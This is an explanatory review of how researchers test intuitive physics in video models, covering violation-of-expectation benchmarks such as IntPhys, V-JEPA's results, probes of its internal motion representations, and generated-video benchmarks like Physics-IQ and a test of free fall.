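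A matched pair of clips isn't enough if the network always makes larger errors on, say, an empty floor. Many tests therefore use sets of four. In two clips a ball rolls behind the screen, and in the other two there is no ball at the start. Each pair with the same beginning has one clip that ends with a ball and one that ends without. The empty floor is impossible in one pair and correct in the other, so a network that just predicts empty floors badly gets one pair right and one wrong.

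### V-JEPA

Ronan Riochet and co-authors applied this method to networks in IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes, first released in 2018, that tests object permanence, constant shape and continuous motion. In 2022 Luis Piloto and co-authors presented PLATO, a network that learned intuitive physics using masks that mark which pixels belong to which object. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) count such masks as built-in knowledge. Some psychologists hold that infants also start with built-in knowledge of objects, so it matters whether a network can learn intuitive physics without it.

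V-JEPA, the network that Garrido and colleagues tested, receives video without object masks. Its encoder turns the video into numerical representations, and a second part predicts the representations of hidden regions. Both parts learn together from ordinary videos, so the encoder can discard unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98 per cent of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, another simulated benchmark, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did only slightly better than untrained networks when asked to name the impossible clip in each pair.

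Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in a learned representation is the key. But Bordes and colleagues later gave the same IntPhys test to Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video generator that they class with the pixel predictors, and it scored 85 per cent. VideoMAEv2 scored 59. Learned representations may help, but a network can evidently do well without V-JEPA's training method. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* also found that, in models used for control, such training doesn't guarantee accurate dynamics.

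### Which impossible events V-JEPA detects

Garrido and colleagues also trained five smaller copies of V-JEPA on instructional videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks. These are the average accuracies where training made a clear difference:

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Hidden objects persist | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Motion is continuous | 86.3% | 51.2% |
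| IntPhys | Shape stays constant | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall off platforms | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Hidden objects persist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Motion is continuous | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Objects don't change course unprompted | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Hidden objects persist | 72.1% | 52.5% |

The untrained networks scored above 50 per cent on GRASP by using accidental differences between the clips, so 50 per cent is not always the right baseline. V-JEPA's 62.0 per cent for unprompted changes of course is therefore only a modest success.

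Training V-JEPA made no clear difference on tests of constant colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or of gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab failures are not informative, because those tests depend on an earlier video that is too far back for V-JEPA's short memory. The failure on collisions is more relevant to physical laws, because a collision is the simplest case of one object changing another's motion.

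For each property, the researchers also chose the number of input frames that gave the best score. With the same number for every property, V-JEPA's scores fell somewhat but stayed above chance.

V-JEPA's success doesn't depend on fine details of its training. A version with 115 million parameters scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys, and hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered the score by only about 5 points. Training on just 128 hours of unique video, repeated to give about 30 years of footage in total, still gave over 70 per cent on every IntPhys property. The kind of video mattered more. Training only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, left the network's accuracy close to chance.

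### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues built a harder test, IntPhys 2, because V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum score on the first one. The new test has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The best results on its 344 held-out videos, published in August 2025, were 56.4 per cent for V-JEPA 2 and 56.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People scored 92.4 per cent.

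V-JEPA 2's score corresponds to 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty. The comparison with people favours the network, because people judged each video separately rather than in pairs. Part of the drop may be because objects stay hidden for longer, since these networks process only a few seconds of video at once. If so, the test measures memory as well as physics.

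Video artefacts also affect the scores. One part of IntPhys 2 contains three versions of each clip that look the same to people but differ slightly, for example in compression or in the clouds. Some models gave different answers for different versions of the same clip.

These models are old, and Meta's *Leaderboard* tracks newer ones on IntPhys 2. So the 2025 scores are better evidence that success on IntPhys didn't transfer to harder scenes than they are of what current models can do.

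### Where the networks represent motion

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues trained probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy rose abruptly from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, although its prediction errors had barely distinguished possible from impossible clips in Garrido and colleagues' test. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), probes on a 12-layer VideoMAE were most accurate at layer 5.

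Joseph and colleagues also probed for the motion of a simulated ball. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the first layers, but direction became readable only at the jump. A physics engine would use direction to judge whether a movement is possible. But in these networks, the activations that encode direction overlapped with those that distinguish impossible clips no more than random activations would.

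This is some evidence, though not strong, against one shared set of physical variables. Many IntPhys violations involve objects that vanish or change shape, which a model can detect without using the direction of motion.

The team then blocked attention between nearby patches of video in the layers around the jump:

| Attention blocked between patches | R² for direction | Accuracy on impossible clips | Accuracy on still images |
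|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Close in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Close in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Close in both, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues infer that both abilities depend on the same local comparisons. The table only partly supports this. Blocking attention across time reduced detection of impossible clips to near chance but left direction fairly readable. In the last row, direction was almost lost but some detection remained.

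The team could also change the direction that the probes read, but only by altering dozens of components of the activations together. They did not test whether this changed the movement V-JEPA 2 predicted, so it is unclear whether the network uses this direction to make predictions.

### Imitating the nearest training case

Video generators offer a more direct test, because researchers can measure the motion in the generated videos. *How far is video generation from world model?* (Bingyi Kang et al., 2024) trained generators on simple simulated mechanics, so the researchers knew exactly which cases the training data contained. In cases outside the range of that data, the generators imitated the nearest training case instead of following the physical law.

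Suppose every training video shows a ball rolling without friction at 1 to 2 metres per second, and a new video begins with a ball rolling at 3. By Newton's first law the ball should continue at 3, but a generator that imitates the nearest training case slows it to 2. Within the training range, applying the law and imitating the nearest case give almost the same answer. Fluid simulators also do worse outside their training range, but a larger error alone doesn't show that a model is imitating. In this example, the error suggests imitation because the ball's wrong speed matches the nearest training case.

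This resembles context parroting, except that the generator copies from its training data instead of its input. Repeating the experiment on a commercial generator would require knowing its training data, which companies rarely publish, so it is hard to tell how far the strongest models of 2026 still imitate this way. Unusual scenes provide an indirect test, because the training data is less likely to contain close matches.

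### Physics-IQ

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 such experiments for their benchmark Physics-IQ. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. A model receives the start of the scene and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real recording in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. The team filmed each experiment twice, and a score of 100 per cent means the generated video is as close to the first recording as the second recording is. The best of the models originally tested scored 29.5 per cent, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

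Physics-IQ measures how closely a video matches a recording, not whether it obeys a physical law. For example, a ball that falls at constant speed crosses the same pixels as one that accelerates over the same distance, so the video gets a full score for where the movement occurs. A video can also lose points for showing a physically possible outcome that differs from the recorded one.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) also found that about 35 per cent of the text prompts were unclear or wrong, and 30 per cent of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After corrections, six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8. Scores can depend heavily on things other than physics. With the original prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 but only 15.7 in April 2026. Better prompts raised the April score to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera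 movement.

In July 2026, *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* reported 40.4 for LingBot-Video and 39.5 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 on the corrected benchmark. These were the best scores among the open models it compared.

### Measuring laws in generated video

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, published a more direct test in October 2026. It has 40 tasks and needs no reference recordings. Software tracks the objects in a generated video and checks a relation in which the unknown scale cancels. For two pendulums of lengths L₁ and L₂ with periods T₁ and T₂, the error is

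e = |(T₁/T₂)² / (L₁/L₂) − 1|

and the score for this relation is 1/(1 + e/0.2), so an error of 20 per cent halves it. Physical measurements make up 85 per cent of a video's total score. The other 15 per cent is for consistency, for example whether objects stay visible and keep their identity. If a video's consistency is too low, its physics score doesn't count.

ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first of eight models with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. The eight included no model from Google or OpenAI. Scores varied enormously between tasks:

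| Task | What should happen | Best model | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | The liquid settles at one level | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Reflection | Light leaves a mirror at the angle it arrived | 96.2 | 33.7 |
| Pendulums of different mass | The periods are equal | 80.4 | 53.1 |
| Free fall | Distance grows as time squared | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Collision of equal masses | Momentum is conserved | 26.1 | 15.2 |

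A single frame can show a level liquid correctly, but free fall is correct only if the timing is right. 机器之心's *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考* (2026), a Chinese press article about the benchmark, reports an average physics score of only 13.88 out of 100 for free fall. All the free-fall videos passed the consistency check, which alone is worth up to 15 points. In two sample clips in the article, from Seedance and Wan, the ball falls at nearly constant speed. Free fall was also the hardest case for all eight models in RigidBench, so a fault in one benchmark is unlikely to explain the low score.

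The measurements seem sound under simple conditions, since animations that Gao and colleagues calculated from the laws scored 97.5 on average. Generated videos are harder to measure. When the software ranked pairs of them, it agreed with a human rater 52 per cent of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 57 per cent of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the failure on free fall is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

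*Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models did worse when a scene involved several laws in succession than when it involved one. When laws act in succession, each stage can start correctly only if the position and velocity at the end of the previous stage are right.

### Can surprise reveal a quantitative law?

IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel-lab test only qualitative properties. Their gravity tests check whether an unsupported object falls, not how fast. A ball that fell at constant speed would stay visible, keep its shape and move continuously, so a network could pass every test and still predict the wrong motion. The Cosmos models illustrate this, as Cosmos-Predict1-4B scored 85 per cent on IntPhys, but the newer Cosmos 3 Super scored only 34.5 on free fall, the best result of the eight.

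Tests of generated video can also underestimate what a network has learned. A generator has to draw every frame correctly, while a surprise test only compares how well a network predicts two videos. V-JEPA 2 doesn't generate video, but it contains information about a ball's acceleration, and its predictions might depend on that information.

The same doubt about interpretation applies to infants, who may look longer at an impossible scene because something about its appearance attracts them. Psychologists reduce this risk by first showing infants similar scenes until they lose interest, but Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem. V-JEPA's success shows that a network can learn to detect some violations without built-in knowledge of objects, but not that infants learn the same way.

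A surprise test could target the law of falling. In four equal intervals, a ball dropped from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. The impossible clip would show it covering equal distances instead, while starting and ending in the same places at the same times. A second pair would show a ball that a motor lowers on a string at constant speed, so the steady motion would be correct and the accelerating motion wrong. A network that predicts steady motion better than accelerating motion would fail the first pair. The clips should also use heights and camera distances that are rare in the training videos, so that a network is less likely to pass by imitating those videos.
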